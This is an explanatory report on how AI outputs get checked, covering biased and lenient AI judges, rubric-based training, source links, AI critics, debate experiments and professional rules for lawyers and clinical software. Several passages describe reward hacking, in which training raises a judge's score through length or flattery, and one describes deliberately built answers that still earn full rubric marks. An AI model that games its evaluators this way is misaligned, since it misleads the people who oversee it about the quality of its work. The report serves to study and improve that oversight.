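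The AI judges rarely chose the human summary. Most of them favoured the AI summary more strongly when the two summaries shared fewer words. When the wording was similar, they often chose based on the order of the summaries. Larger models tended to pick the second summary, and smaller models tended to pick the first.

The AI summaries may have been better, since people have also preferred AI summaries in some studies. But the judges favoured even summaries written by a very small model, so quality is a less convincing explanation. The judges were also small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

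Dividing a judgement into criteria doesn't necessarily remove these biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study in which judges favoured models from their own family even when they used rubrics. It also cites research linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A judge may therefore favour smooth, predictable text partly because it resembles what it would have written.

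AI judges can also be too lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five judges with the panel's majority verdict, and all five wrongly passed criteria more often than they wrongly failed them. GPT-5 wrongly passed about 4% of all the criteria it marked. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10% in medicine and 20% in science.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Training can then raise the score by increasing the bias, for example by making answers longer or more flattering.

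### Making rubrics harder to game

One response is to look for a rubric's gaps before training begins. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to write bad answers that still get full marks. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name. The system confirms that the flaw is serious, revises the rubric and checks that the bad answer now loses marks. It repeats this for up to seven rounds.

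The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one go. Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, the same AI model writes the bad answers, judges their flaws and repairs the rubric, so it can fix only the gaps it detects. For example, it might easily miss that a trial with 600 patients can't rule out rare liver damage.

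An output can also make up for a serious failure by doing well on the other criteria, as the revised migraine summary did. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks some criteria as essential and sets the whole score to zero if an output clearly fails one. If the specialist made the safety criterion essential, the revised summary's score would drop from 81% to 0.

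Yu and colleagues also use ordinary programs for as much of the marking as possible. An AI model finds the relevant value in the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. On answers designed to fool the judge, this system wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% without the program. Showing the model the correct value raised the rate to 22.4%. The tests used questions about images, but a program could also check the 1.2 days and the word count in the migraine rubric.

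Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly left out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would earn a reward every time. With their largest model, the science score from the stronger judge still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when training used every criterion.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, added criteria gradually instead. When they trained models to write stories using only one criterion, such as character development, performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but the stories' overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest one half the weight. The judge also compared pairs of stories rather than scoring each one.

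Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence of real improvement than another AI judge's score, although the annotators did not compare the stories with those of a model given ordinary rubric training. On HealthBench, 13 general criteria produced a gain of 14.6%, slightly more than the 13.5% from rubrics tailored to each question. Gunjal and colleagues had found that general rubrics worked poorly, so how a rubric is used in training may matter as much as how specific it is.

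### Disagreement and expert audits

Combining experts' views into one rubric can hide disagreement. Suppose half of a panel thinks a drug summary should list every dose the trial tested and gives this a weight of +4, while the other half considers the list clutter and gives it −4. The average weight is 0, so listing the doses has no effect on the score, although every expert thought it mattered.

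Forum AI refers deep disagreements to a larger group and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. The company acknowledges that a single label can remove meaningful ambiguity, and it plans to mark contested cases in future. HealthBench has a smaller set of criteria that several doctors have confirmed. Motwani and colleagues' method produced a larger gain on this set, 25.4%. However, a score based only on agreed criteria does not measure performance on the contested ones.

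Experts can also audit a sample of outputs from time to time. None of these studies tested this, but their results suggest that one check before training is not enough. GPT-4o-mini's new passes became less reliable as training continued, and the stronger judge's scores in *Rubric Dropout* peaked long before training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer an automatic warning that could help time an audit. They measure how much a model's writing changes when it is given the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. But the measure depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

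Experts would need to examine outputs that scored well, because training makes those more common. If 5% of them contain a serious error, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. At the headache specialists' pace of 36 minutes per evaluation, reviewing that sample would take 36 hours, and the experts would still have to notice the error. They should probably judge each output before seeing its rubric score, because Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the original model's answers only when the panel worked without the rubric.

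## Source links, smaller tasks and AI critics as aids to checking

Expert audits are slow partly because the expert must find and read the relevant evidence before judging anything. Software can take over some of this work by linking each claim in a summary to its source passage, splitting a long check into short ones, or having an AI model point out possible errors. Non-experts can use the same aids, but an aid that saves effort can also lead people to accept things they would otherwise have questioned.

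### Links from claims to passages

A reader given a citation to a 60-page report still has to find the right page. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested links from phrases in an AI summary to phrases in the source.

Their program gives GPT-4 three instructions in turn: summarise the document, split the summary into small claims, and match each claim to a passage. The reader sees the summary and source side by side, and pointing at a claim highlights its passage. A claim the model invented either has no link or links to a related passage that may contradict it.

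The links are AI output too, so they can be wrong. Doctors checked 159 links in summaries of ten medical notes and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly inaccurate and 12 incorrect. One of the slightly inaccurate links joined "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", which often but not always causes both.

Twenty people then answered questions about patients' notes, with links for half the questions. Each question had five options, any number of which could be right, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

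| Summary | Right answers with links | Right answers without links |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a real GPT-4 error | 70% | 12.5% |
| Checked by doctors beforehand | 90% | 75% |

The first difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the second could be. The links also cut the average time spent on questions about faulty summaries from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. People were about equally confident with and without the links, so those who got the answer wrong without them had little sense that anything was wrong.

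The researchers had written tricky questions about the errors, so the gain in everyday reading would probably be smaller. The 12.5% is more striking because the notes were typically about 300 words, short enough to read in full in a couple of minutes.

Links don't help a reader understand the passage they lead to. In one summary, the phrase "an abnormal heart sound" links to "II/VI SEM at apex radiating to axilla". A patient can see that the phrase has some basis in the notes, but needs a doctor to say whether it is a fair description.

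### Passages compared with AI explanations

A tool can also show the reader a few relevant paragraphs, or have a model explain why an answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options with giving people the full document. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, about 30% of which were wrong.

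One article described an experiment in Scotland that gave predators other food so that they would leave a rare bird's nests alone. The correct answer was that attacks on nests fell from 53% to 22%. The false one was that predator sightings fell by 70%, which sounds just as plausible.

One group had the full article, a second had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the third had only an AI explanation.

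| Help | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the false acceptance rate in the last column is (0.3 + share accepted − accuracy) / 0.6.

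The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the same figures imply that people who had the explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, along with about 98% of the right ones. Their high score on the right answers made up for the errors they missed. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy might therefore choose the explanations because they were fastest. If 95% of the tool's answers were right, the same behaviour would produce a higher accuracy figure without catching a larger share of the errors.

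The explanations were unusually one-sided. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer, which may have made the explanations seem more independent than they were. Explanations that gave the case for and against an answer might do less harm.

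The paragraphs also had a weakness with answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to an animal. People with the full article did best on these, though their lead over people with three paragraphs could be due to chance. People with only the paragraphs also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because they couldn't find support for everything in the list.

These results come from people who looked at the material, because Irons and colleagues excluded responses from those who apparently hadn't. Outside experiments, many readers never open a source unless prompted.

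### Why links don't reveal omissions

Source links can expose a false claim in a summary but not an omission, because each link starts from words in the summary. In the example of the town that made its buses free, a reader could click on "12% more trips" and find the right page. But the summary never mentions the £300,000 overspend, so no link leads to page 41.

Readers who check source links can miss dropped qualifications for a similar reason. The claim that free fares increased trips by 12% would link to the sentence with that figure. If the warning about petrol prices comes three pages later, the link makes the claim look better supported than it is. Claims that something never happened are also hard to link, because no single passage can support them.

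Links can also run from the source to the summary. In *Traceable Text*, holding down a key highlights every source passage that the summary covers, so the unhighlighted text is what the summary left out. This is practical for a 300-word medical note. With a 60-page report and a one-page summary, nearly everything would be unhighlighted, and the reader would have to read the report to decide which omissions mattered.

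*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study in which six food scientists used a tool that answers questions from a database of facts extracted from research papers and shows where each fact came from. One scientist doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. The source described an experiment in which researchers had injected the curcumin.

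The same scientist noticed that an answer about heart disease relied on very little evidence. The tool had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. Correcting the search term brought up much more evidence, but the scientist had to know enough to expect more. Lee and colleagues point out that when the tool fails to retrieve a fact that the user doesn't know, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

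### Summarising a book in pieces

Some checks are too long for one person even with good links. In 2021, OpenAI researchers tried dividing the work. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, most of them novels, although the model could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. The method works like this:

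1. A program cuts the book into chunks of about 600 tokens, which gives roughly 200 chunks for an average book.
2. The model summarises each chunk, using its summaries of earlier chunks as context.
3. The program joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group.
4. The same thing happens again, usually twice more, until one summary covers the whole book.

To train the model, labelers compared two summaries of the same text and chose the better one. They judged each summary only against the text the model was summarizing at that step, either a chunk of the book or a group of lower-level summaries, so they never had to read the whole book.

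Reading a whole book took a labeler more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour. Wu and colleagues estimated that this took over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. In the time needed for about 100,000 small tasks, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

The 50-fold saving applies to training, where each judgement of a small task is useful by itself. It doesn't make a particular book summary 50 times faster to check. Comparing two summaries of one chunk took about four minutes, including the reading. At that rate, 200 chunks would take more than 13 hours, slightly longer than reading the book, and checking the higher levels would add to that. Unlike reading a novel from beginning to end, though, the chunk comparisons could be split among 200 people, who would each spend about four minutes.

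### Details lost low in the tree

Suppose a detective novel mentions in chapter 2 that the gardener is left-handed, and this later identifies the murderer. The model summarising that chunk has no reason to include the detail, and a labeler who has read only the chunk would probably approve the summary without it. The next level works from the summaries, so the model there can't include the detail and the labeler can't notice that it is missing. Every step can therefore pass its check even though the final summary omits the clue that solves the murder.

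The losses add up even when each step is fairly reliable. If an important detail has a 90% chance of surviving each of four levels, it has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of reaching the final summary. Some themes never enter the tree. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds through many small incidents, each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

Missing context can also create errors. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that he is inviting her to dance. The model saw only a short passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler who saw only the same passage could easily have agreed.

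To test the final summaries, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and about 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than the labelers' own. The model's summaries also scored lower than its work on any separate step, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers consult the original text when lower-level summaries were confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because their models could read only a little text at once and it would have made the labelers' job harder. Access to the text would have helped with contradictions, but probably not with missing clues, because leaving out a clue doesn't make a summary look confusing.

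### Splitting other kinds of task

Models can now read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to summarise it in pieces. People still read at the same speed, so researchers are still looking for ways to involve people only in the parts of a task where they are needed.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took difficult questions where GPT-5-mini was least sure of its overall answer and had the model divide them into an average of about nine subtasks each. The model answered each subtask and rated its confidence. It passed subtasks below 80% confidence to a person, then combined all the answers.

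The results varied widely by type of question. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages from QuALITY, the collection used in the earlier experiments on time limits. It rose by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search, and fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions, spread over eight collections.

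The model sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks for long passages, so most of the improvement on those passages probably came from its own answers.

The method didn't help people detect deception. In some of these questions, people had to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice, and none about whether the AI was being honest. People could answer every subtask correctly and still be no closer to answering the original question. A summary check could fail in the same way if its subtasks covered each sentence but not what the summary had left out.

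### AI critics

An AI critic reads an output and describes a possible flaw, which gives the reader a specific point to check instead of a whole document to search. A critic can also point out omissions, such as an overspend on page 41 that the bus summary doesn't mention. The reader can then turn to that page and decide whether it matters.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested AI critics at OpenAI on short summaries that answered a question about a passage. One passage was about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and its last words reveal that he is Steve from the video game *Minecraft*. The summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critic's response was that it should mention the video game.

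Labelers who saw the critic's comments reported about 50% more flaws in the summaries than those who didn't. People had written some of the summaries to be deliberately misleading, and in those, labelers with the critic's help found the intended flaw 50% more often.

These labelers took most of the flaws they reported straight from the critic. They took about as many from it as unaided labelers found, which implies that they added only about half as many of their own. The critic had probably mentioned some flaws they would have found anyway, but they may also have searched less. If so, a flaw that the critic misses could be more likely to get through than it would be with no critic.

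Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise flawed answers without being able to describe the flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but this gap did not clearly narrow as models grew.

Counting flaws doesn't show whether people reached the right verdict, because a critic can also raise false objections. In the earlier study of short stories, freelancers accepted some false objections from GPT-4's list of possible errors.

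### Too many objections

Scientific peer review shows some effects of making criticism easier to produce. The AAAI conference, one of the largest in AI, added AI reviews to its usual process for 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that people valued these reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed. They also complained that the reviews were long, dwelt on trivial points and sometimes misread the paper, which made more work for authors and other reviewers.

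*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) argues that the hard part is now deciding which objections are justified. A critic might claim that a study's test data had leaked into its training data, even though the study describes how the researchers kept them apart. The reader has to check this before dismissing the objection. If a critic raises 20 objections and each takes five minutes to settle, the reader needs an hour and 40 minutes, which could be longer than it would take to read the original document.

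Using several critics doesn't necessarily help. The same paper cites a study in which scientists judged individual criticisms of articles from *Nature* journals. The AI reviewers found problems that people had missed, but their criticisms overlapped strongly with one another's.

### When a critic improves the verdict

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic is useful. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In some runs, the strong model only defended its own solution. In others, a second copy of the strong model also acted as a critic and could agree or disagree.

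The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

In the successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked what the critic said, for example by tracing the program on an input where the critic said it would fail. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less than it did without a critic. It summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it.

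With only five pairs, this pattern is plausible but not established. The tasks all had answers that a program could check, so the result may not carry over to summaries. If it does, critics would take less work to use, because a single critique gave almost all the benefit and letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing measurable.

### Debates about a passage

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Each system has a reason to find the strongest evidence against the other's answer, so the judge can concentrate on a few disputed points.

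With the bus summary, one side might quote the 12% increase as proof that free fares worked, and the other might quote the paragraph on petrol prices. The judge would need to read two short passages instead of 60 pages, as long as the quotations were accurate and neither side had missed a more important passage.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mixed results of early debate experiments, which used the QuALITY passages. In 2022, short debates did not make people more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debates helped judges who couldn't see the passage, and worked better than a single adviser arguing for one answer. When the judges had all the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently work better than having the judges answer alone.

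This suggests that the debaters helped mainly by quoting a text that the judge hadn't read. Elasky and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. That kind of help is less impressive than helping someone reason better, but it is close to what someone reading a summary of a long document needs.

In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tried debate on summaries, with AI models in every role. Four agents based on Llama 3 debated whether a summary was faithful. Two had to start from the view that it was and two from the view that it wasn't, whatever they would have concluded themselves. If they still disagreed after three rounds, other agents decided.

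A single model checking summaries of council meetings had a balanced accuracy of 68.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 50%. Debate between agents with assigned starting positions raised it to 75.1%, but it reached only 69.1% when the agents chose their own. Agents told that a summary is unfaithful seem to look harder for errors. The debates found more errors but also raised more false alarms.

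Some disagreements had no right answer because the summary was ambiguous. Koupaee and colleagues had linguists examine 770 summary sentences, and 131 were ambiguous. In a similar case from a news summary, Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The sentence is faithful if it means that she spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, but not if it means that Trump commented on both. When both sides of a debate have sound arguments, rewording the summary may be more useful than deciding whether it is faithful.

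### Debates with human judges

Carro and colleagues ran a larger test with 507 people, who judged statements about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

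Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so 57.6% is a modest result. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 right answers out of 92, and a group that size could get 53 by luck. So the evidence that debate moved people away from false beliefs is stronger than the evidence that it made them reliable judges. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for those who were more confident, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but further discussion among the judges did not raise it further.

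AI judges gave less consistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that replaced its human judges with a small, cheap model could therefore get worse verdicts than it would without debate.

### Overreliance on AI help

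An aid can raise people's accuracy without making them better at catching the AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to a question, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

On the 46 questions the model answered correctly, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points, or about eight more right answers. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, or about four more right answers, but this increase was not statistically significant.

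The overall gain is a weighted average of the two, so a more accurate model would raise it even if people responded in the same way. If the model had been right on 90% of the questions, people's accuracy would have risen by about 16 points (0.9 × 17.4 + 0.1 × 5.3) instead of 10, but they would still have gained only 5.3 points on the questions the model got wrong.

People tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right. Wrong suggestions were most harmful on tedious questions, where people used them as a shortcut. But suggestions could also make checking easier, for instance by giving people something specific to look for in a long text.

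Critiques may sway readers similarly. In a very small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement could mean that the critique clarified the paper's merits, or that everyone followed the critique. Agreement alone can't show which, as with the evaluators who agreed because they had all missed the same errors.

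An obvious remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe a document-review tool that hides the AI's evaluation until the reviewer has finished theirs, but they didn't measure whether this helps. Lee and colleagues' food-science tool shows the evidence before the answer. One scientist looked through the evidence first, another found the order confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the button that revealed the answer.

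### What each aid supplies

Checking takes a criterion, evidence, competence and time. These aids mostly supply evidence and time.

| Aid | Evidence | Time | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source links | Passages behind the claims, but not what the summary omits | Less searching | None |
| Smaller tasks | Only the piece being judged | Short jobs that many people can share | None, though a hard piece can go to an expert |
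| AI critique | Passages behind each objection, including omitted ones | Less searching, but false objections to rule out | Some, if the critic knows more than the reader |
| Debate | Passages that either side chooses to quote | Two short arguments to read instead of the source | Some, on the same condition |
| Suggested answers | Little, unless they come with passages | Fewer possibilities to consider | The model's, with no way to tell when it is wrong |

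When a long document is in plain language, source links help the reader check the claims in its summary, and an AI critic can look for what the summary leaves out. The reader can settle most objections by reading the passage in question.

Competence is harder to supply. In the migraine example, a critic could explain why the trial was too small to show that the drug is safe for the liver, and many laypeople could follow the explanation. But a model could object just as fluently to a sound claim. Readers could use the trial report to check the number of patients, though not to tell whether the reasoning was right.

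Elasky and colleagues suggest testing a critic before relying on it, to see whether it spots errors better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For specialist summaries, that test needs cases that experts have already assessed.

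## How much checking different fields require

Source links and AI critics make checking easier, but it still takes time, and people have to decide which outputs to check. Some professions leave that decision to the person using the AI, while others set written rules.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple way to decide is to compare the cost of a check with what it saves on average. Let p be the chance that an output contains a material error, meaning one that could change what the reader does. Let d be the chance that the check catches the error, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of checking. The check is worth doing when

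p × d × L > c.

Suppose a company uses AI to summarise its contracts with suppliers, and each summary has a 5% chance of a material error. A lawyer charges $100 to compare a summary with its contract, and catches 80% of these errors. If an error would cost the company $10,000, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $400, four times its price. If an error would cost $500, the check saves only $20 on average, so the company would do better to skip it. The check breaks even when an error would cost $2,500.

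A cheaper check can be worthwhile even when a full one isn't. Suppose looking up the two most important clauses costs $10 and catches half the errors, while rereading the summary without the contract costs $5 and catches a tenth of them.

| Check | Cost | Errors caught | Average net gain if an error costs $10,000 | If an error costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the whole contract | $100 | 80% | $300 | −$80 |
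| Look up two clauses | $10 | 50% | $240 | $2.50 |
| Reread the summary alone | $5 | 10% | $45 | −$2.50 |

The result depends heavily on who does the checking. If a colleague with no legal training caught only 15% of the errors, a $100 check would save an average of only $75, even on the $10,000 contracts. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the lawyer wrongly flags one good summary in ten, and each false alarm costs $200 to sort out, each check costs about $19 more.

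The loss from a mistake should include harm to other people. A lawyer who skips a check saves their own time, but the client bears the harm from most mistakes. People who count only their own losses will check too little, which is one reason for professions to make checking a duty.

The error rate, p, is usually the hardest number to find. Published error rates for summaries of short texts range from under 1% to over 20%, so a company that wants to know its rate will have to check some of its own summaries.

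### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a reviewer picks 60 claims at random from a large collection of AI summaries, checks each against its source, and finds no errors. If 5% of all the claims were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked.

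| Claims checked, all correct | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 60 claims turns out to be wrong, the limit rises to about 8%.

This calculation assumes that every claim had the same chance of selection. A reviewer who picks claims that are easy to look up will mostly test names and dates. It also assumes that errors are spread out. If they tend to cluster in certain summaries, checking 60 claims from three summaries reveals much less than checking one claim from each of 60.

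The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, the limit is about 6% instead of 5%. If they catch 30%, it is about 16%. A bigger sample doesn't fix this, because a reviewer who never notices a certain kind of error could check 3,000 claims and miss every error of that kind.

Even when few claims are wrong, many long summaries can still contain errors, so someone who needs whole summaries to be right should sample whole summaries rather than individual claims.

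Finally, the limit applies only to the collection the reviewer sampled. As with any track record, it may not hold for a different kind of document or a new version of the model.

### Sampling for omissions

No sample of claims, however large, can reveal omissions, so the reviewer needs a second sample, drawn from the source.

One method is to choose some documents at random and have a reader list the important points in each before seeing its summary. The reviewer then counts how many of those points the summary includes. If the summaries include all of 60 randomly chosen points, the omission rate is below about 5%, under the same assumptions as before. The reader has to decide which points are important, so two readers may get different results.

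Checking random pages is quicker but works poorly for a single long document. In the bus report, the £300,000 overspend appears on one page out of 60, so a reviewer who reads six random pages has a 10% chance of finding it. They would probably do better to read the sections where unwelcome facts tend to appear, such as cost tables, lists of exclusions and sections on limitations. This improves the check of one report, but it can't give an error rate because the pages aren't a random sample.

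Rare omissions can matter a lot. Suppose researchers use AI to search 5,000 abstracts for studies of a treatment, and 50 of them are relevant. The AI keeps 300 abstracts, including 40 of the relevant ones, and rejects the other 4,700. It has missed a fifth of the relevant studies, but because only 0.2% of its rejections are wrong, a random sample of 60 rejected abstracts has an 88% chance of containing no mistakes.

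### Lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) is the largest organisation of lawyers in the US. Its ethics committee wrote in Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), that lawyers who rely on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent review could breach their duty of competence. How much review is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The opinion interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, but each state sets the binding rules for its own lawyers.

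One of the committee's examples is a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer could first read a small set of the contracts and compare them with the summaries. If the summaries were accurate, that could justify relying on the tool for the rest. The committee added that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, especially if the lawyer has had good experience with it.

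The opinion gives no sample size, and a small test can miss a high error rate. If a lawyer finds no material errors in 20 summaries, the error rate could still be as high as 14%, which would mean 70 bad summaries in a set of 500 contracts. Reading the contracts for the test also lets the lawyer check the summaries for omissions.

The duty is stricter for court documents. Before filing anything, lawyers should review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors. The ABA's committee counted failing to mention a controlling authority, such as an earlier decision that the court has to follow, as one of these errors. So lawyers have to look for omissions as well as false statements, even when the tool has a good record.

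Anyone who presents a document to a US federal court, including a person without a lawyer, certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its claims. A New York judge applied this rule in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), after lawyers suing an airline cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, but noted that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper.

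Some courts have added rules about AI. In 2023, the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas amended its local rules to require lawyers to review and verify any computer-generated content.

Anyone can use a legal database to confirm in a minute that a decision exists, but confirming that it supports the argument requires reading it, usually with some legal training. A lawyer who only checks that the citations are real will miss a real decision that contradicts the claim it is cited to support.

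### Clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses instead on whether the user of medical software can check its recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria. The fourth is that it lets professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

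To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it did in clinical studies. The output should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. In one example from the guidance, software uses a database of trials to rank approved cancer drugs for a patient. It identifies the full trial reports and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and the comparison group. A specialist would have wanted these details in the summary of the migraine trial.

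The professional must also have enough time and training to use this information. The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when people have to act quickly. Doctors may follow bad advice or fail to do something because the software didn't suggest it.

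The FDA, for example, doesn't intend to enforce medical device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours remains a device. In radiology, the FDA would not enforce the rules for software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings for a professional to revise, but it would for software that also analyses the image.

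Software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals also counts as a medical device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some of it. A clear explanation doesn't help patients much if they can't judge it.

The test has limits as a rule about checking. It applies to what developers intend the software to do, so a product can meet it even if doctors never open the trial reports. A product that fails the test falls under the FDA's rules for devices but isn't banned. The guidance is non-binding, and developers may use other methods to satisfy the law.

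### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing checks on AI tools that decrease as a tool builds a track record. Under a state programme that can temporarily waive some laws for companies trying out AI services, a chatbot from Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in January 2026.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of doctor review for an AI that renews prescriptions. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it, and in the third, doctors review only a random sample. The AI can renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions, but it can't start new ones or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

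According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the US law firm Dinsmore, doctors must check the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% of prescriptions after that. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a good record with one class may be weak evidence about another. But even if all 250 renewals in a class are safe, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be about 1.2%.

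In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board opposed the plan and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the members were worried about automatically renewing drugs that can have side effects or interact with others. Alan Smith, the head of the board, said its members had learned of the pilot from the news. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objects that under plans like this, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

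Yesil (2026) reports in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that, in early results, doctors agreed with Doctronic's recommendations in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second review. The state's plan calls for further review of cases in which the doctor and the AI disagree. If only those cases are reviewed again, the agreement rate can only rise, and mistakes made by both the doctor and the AI go undetected. Yesil also points out that agreement doesn't show that patients avoid harm in the long run.

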